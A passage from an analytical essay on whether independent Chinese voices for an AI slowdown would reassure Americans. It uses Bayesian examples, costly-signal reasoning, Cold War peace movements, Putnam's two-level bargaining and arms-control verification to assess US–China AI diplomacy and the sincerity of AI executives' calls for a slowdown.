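The observer learns much less about the rulers from the same group. The rulers' plans for missiles have little effect on whether eleven people meet in a flat, so the group might form with probability 0.30 in a country whose rulers would answer restraint with restraint, and 0.25 in one whose rulers would not. The observer's belief that the rulers would reciprocate then rises only from 50% to about 55%, which is 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.125).

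In a stricter country, groups almost never form. The observer might put the probability of silence at 0.95 if public demand is real and 0.99 if it is not. Silence would then lower the observer's estimate that the demand is real from 50% to about 49%.

| What the observer learns | What it is evidence about | Probability if true | Probability if false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official body speaks for peace | Public demand | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
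| A group forms despite repression | Public demand | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% |
| A group forms despite repression | Rulers who would reciprocate | 0.30 | 0.25 | 55% |
| No group forms where groups almost never do | Public demand | 0.95 | 0.99 | 49% |

The last row is roughly China's situation, and silence there is almost no evidence either way. But if a group formed in such a country, it would be strong evidence of public demand. On the same numbers, the probability of a group forming would be 0.05 with public demand and 0.01 without it, so belief in public demand would rise to 83%.

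The conclusion a reader should reach also depends on his starting estimate. A sceptic who starts at 10% and learns of the group that formed despite repression should raise his estimate to 40% for public demand but only to 12% for the rulers. He can take the evidence seriously and still oppose a slowdown.

The figure of 0.05 is arguably too low for the Trust Group. The Soviet Union had about 270 million people, so eleven founders could surely have come forward even if almost nobody agreed with them. With 0.20 instead, the observer's belief in public demand rises only to 60%. The 15 signatures that Aleksandr Shatravka and his workmate collected at a Siberian timber plant are in some ways better evidence, because they came from people who happened to work there.

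### Costly signals

The gap between 0.30 and 0.05 comes from repression. If founding a peace group carried no risk, people might do it for company or attention, and an observer would learn little from it. A costly signal is a statement or act that is informative because an insincere person would be unlikely to accept its consequences.

A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if it addresses the specific reason for doubt. Going to jail would not have disproved the suspicion that members of the Trust Group wanted exit visas, since the authorities sometimes let troublesome people leave. Anatoly Vasilevsky's refusal to trade his signature for a visa was much better evidence of sincerity. But it doesn't show how many other people agreed with him, since a person can suffer terribly for an opinion that nobody else in the country holds.

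A Chinese scholar who warns that people could lose control of AI now faces few consequences, because officials say much the same. MIRI's list includes a 2023 speech in which China's ambassador to the United Nations said that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". China risked little by making these statements because it was behind in AI.

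Supporting a slowdown is probably riskier, because it is plainly not the official position. On 2 December 2026, at a forum in Hong Kong that Tsinghua co-hosted, several senior Chinese advisers rejected the American calls to slow down. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee. "Development is paramount," Gao said, opposing restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another".

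This weakens the hope that Chinese scientists will unite behind a pause, but it makes Zeng's position more informative. A scholar who mainly wanted to please officials could have said what Gao said. Zeng instead said in February that it was better to slow down a bit, though his statement would be more informative if he repeated it now.

### Agreements without a counterpart

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American campaigners had spent years demanding a test ban. Although no independent Soviet movement had joined them, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. This was a fairly easy case, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, outsiders could detect such tests from far away, and the treaty let both sides keep testing underground. Still, it shows that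 a movement without a counterpart does not always fail.

Washington and Beijing have also begun to talk about AI without any Chinese movement pushing them. *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports an interview with Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States. He said the two governments held their first AI dialogue during Xi's visit in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for communication about AI incidents. Xie wanted them to "jointly install guardrails and brakes". The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway program for an attack by the other, though it would not slow AI development in either country.

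A weaker version of the claim still holds. Campaigners without a counterpart give their opponents an easy line of attack and lose time answering it, though movements sometimes succeed despite such handicaps.

### Pressure from abroad

Political scientists have studied how people who cannot influence their own government use foreign allies. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known account in their 1998 book *Activists beyond Borders*. They called the pattern a boomerang. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises the steps:

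1. A government blocks local activists who want to change its policy.
2. The activists ask international organisations for help.
3. Those organisations rally foreign governments or international bodies.
4. The foreigners put pressure on the government that blocked the activists.

The Trust Group tried the boomerang strategy in July 1982, when it asked Western peace groups for messages and visits. Western protests may have helped to free Sergei Batovrin from a psychiatric hospital, but the same pressure could not have removed an SS-20 missile. Soviet leaders gave up little by releasing one prisoner, and they would not give up missiles so easily.

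Nobody in China is known to have appealed to campaigners abroad for help on AI, so foreign campaigners who want Chinese allies have to make the first approach. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes this pattern, in which international organisations meet an obstacle in international policy, start a campaign themselves, and then bring in local people. END did this in the 1980s when it wrote its appeal in London and then sought signatures in Prague. Sanders did something similar when opponents at home told him that China would never cooperate.

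Local activists who ask for foreign help have decided what they want, but when foreigners start the campaign, it is much less clear whom it represents. In 1984, for example, Charter 77 angrily rejected an opinion that END had attributed to it. A Western group that quotes Zeng on superintelligence but leaves out his hope for a "super altruistic" AI misrepresents him in a similar way.

### Bargaining on two levels

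Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, explained how foreign pressure can succeed by looking at what happens inside governments. His *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) treats a negotiation as two games played at once. Leaders bargain with each other, and each also bargains at home with ministries, parties and interest groups. A deal is possible only if some version of it can win enough support in both countries.

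Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to spend more, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to stop holding down the price of oil. He found that a powerful minority within each government had wanted the policy all along but could not get it past colleagues, though each government appeared to have given in to foreigners. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant and "let himself be pushed". Some American officials invited foreign negotiators to press them harder about oil imports. Putnam concluded that the changes needed both the foreign pressure and the domestic minority.

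Gorbachev's arms cuts fit this account well, because reformers in Moscow used American scientists to strengthen proposals they already favoured. On this view, the most useful counterpart is a faction inside the rival government that is losing an argument and could win it with outside help. The account is also the best reason to think insiders may achieve more than independent groups. Velikhov could take a proposal to Gorbachev, whereas the Trust Group's letters went unanswered.

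Insiders do little to reassure voters who fear one-sided restraint. Velikhov argued against Soviet weapons in private, so a voter in Ohio could not have known about it in 1983. If a Chinese official were quietly arguing for a slower pace today, Americans probably wouldn't know either. A campaigner may need an insider to influence Beijing and a visible critic to influence Washington, and one person is unlikely to be both.

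Yaqiu Wang expects American negotiators to bring the pressures of an open debate to any talks on AI, and Chinese negotiators to arrive with a more unified position. Putnam's theory suggests this both helps and hurts each side. An American negotiator can truthfully say that Congress would reject a weak agreement, which may win concessions. A Chinese negotiator with Xi's approval can promise more, because no parliament or campaign group can stop him from delivering it. But if Xi later changed his mind, nobody at home could make him keep the promise.

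Putnam also warned against treating a government as a single person. He wrote that its leading officials disagree on nearly every important issue, so one should speak of "the state, they". Beijing may therefore be less united than it appears. The internet regulator wants people to be alert to extreme loss of control, while Gao wants nothing to hinder development. Foreigners can't see how such differences are handled in private.

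### Verification in place of trust

If inspectors can tell whether a rival is complying with a treaty, nobody needs to know what its citizens think. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, Soviet and American inspectors watched each other's missiles being destroyed, and each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no provision for inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Western peace campaigners could not have learned this from the Soviet Peace Committee. The West got much of its information from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. In a country with free newspapers and courts, someone like him might have spoken out sooner. Independent groups can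 therefore help with verification as well as trust, much as Havel argued when he linked disarmament to the freedom to criticise one's own government.

Verifying an AI agreement would be difficult. The data centres that train the most advanced models need enormous amounts of electricity, so satellites can find them, but satellite images don't show what the computers are doing. Inspectors would have to look at chips, records or software, and both governments have military and commercial reasons to refuse. A counterpart might help persuade them to accept inspections, and so might an insider scientist who could explain to his own leaders how inspectors might check a data centre without stealing its secrets.

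### When a counterpart makes things worse

A state that jails its peace campaigners looks untrustworthy, so a persecuted counterpart can strengthen the adversary argument. In the invented example, the group that formed despite repression raised belief in the rulers' good faith from 50% to 55%. Suppose the rulers then jail its members, which they would do with probability 0.6 if they were willing to reciprocate and 0.9 if they were not. Belief in their good faith falls to about 44%. The observer is now less sure that the government wants peace than before the group formed, despite being surer that the public does.

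This is a reasonable way to revise one's beliefs, and campaigners who publicise such arrests should expect it. But how a government treats its critics is only loosely related to whether it keeps treaties. The Soviet state sent Shatravka to a labour camp in 1983 and scrapped its SS-20s a few years later, under a new leader and with foreign inspectors present. A hostile government may keep an agreement because the agreement benefits it or because it would be caught cheating.

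Attention from abroad can also put a counterpart in danger. *Closing Space and the Restructuring of Global Activism* (Chaudhry and Heiss, 2021) describes how Egyptian organisations tried to use their new freedom after the 2011 uprising, and how successive governments then passed laws against political advocacy. The Trust Group suspected that contact with British visitors had contributed to Olga Medvedkova's prosecution, but still asked foreigners to come.

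The people who would go to jail can best judge whether a visit is worth it, so foreign campaigners should ask them before publicising their names. Zeng and Xue don't seem to have suffered for speaking at the Capitol. Xue's institute at Tsinghua publicised the event in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), which it probably wouldn't have done if it expected trouble. But that was in May. If an American campaign adopted a Chinese scholar as its hero after September, it could make him look like an ally of the companies that want to keep chips from China.

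Contact can also harm the American group. Domino Theory opened an article with Sanders's panel, then discussed a report that alleged Chinese influence behind American protests against data centres. Those protesters had mostly complained about electricity, water and noise. An American group that publicises its Chinese contacts helps its opponents make the same accusation, as Western peace groups did in the 1980s when they met the Soviet Peace Committee.

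### How American warnings look from Beijing

A Chinese official could make the adversary argument in reverse by saying that China cannot slow down unless America does, that America will not, and that China therefore cannot. He could support the second claim by citing Trump, who played down the September calls for a slowdown. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications expert whom Qi interviewed, did not expect the companies to slow down either. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said.

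The Global Times applied something like a costly signal test to the American executives. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) starts from the idea that a company that truly wanted to slow down would act accordingly. The article reports that Anthropic's plans for an enormous share offering became public the day before Amodei's essay. The company had also recently agreed to buy computing power worth $35 billion from one supplier and $45 billion from another, and was paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month. OpenAI had released a new model in early September, shortly before its head, Sam Altman, endorsed the slowdown.

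The Global Times picks its evidence to suit the party, but the test is sensible, and sceptics can apply it equally well to Chinese signatories such as Zhipu's chief executive. Failing it proves little in either country, because someone who sincerely wants everyone to slow down together may refuse to stop alone, for the same reason governments give.

Amodei's call for chip controls on China was harder for a reader in Beijing to see as sincere. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Someone who feared that China would race ahead during a slowdown might want these measures, but so might a company that only wanted to hold back its competitors. A Chinese reader therefore can't tell Amodei's motive from the request.

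Some Americans have made sacrifices that are harder to explain away. Jacob Coxon left a job at Anthropic shortly before its share offering. Smith points out that others had done much the same before Coxon, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and expected at the time to lose most of his family's wealth because he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of the state of AI safety. The Hong Kong China News Agency, which reported this to Chinese readers, judged that the executives were half truly afraid and half trying to shut out competitors. It also quoted Zhu Youping, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, who worried that large companies could afford strict safety rules and small ones could not.

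America has what Western campaigners wish China had, including independent groups, open letters, resignations, lawsuits and members of Congress who want to ban superintelligence. A Chinese observer can be nearly certain that many Americans fear AI, but has little reason to believe that they can make their government slow down, and even less to believe that their government would keep its side of a bargain. If a large, free movement in America has not reassured Beijing, a Chinese group of eleven people would probably not reassure Washington.

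Chinese companies may also find the warnings hard to believe because they have not seen what American companies have seen. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Speed up their pace’* that Eric Xu, Huawei's chairman, thinks Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks that American ones describe, and should therefore build faster. Matt Sheehan told Derek Thompson that Americans fit every safety incident into a story about machines as capable as people, while China's leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. The same incident will therefore seem more alarming in San Francisco than in Beijing. If Xu is right, Chinese companies that follow his advice would start to worry only once they had built systems as dangerous as the American ones.
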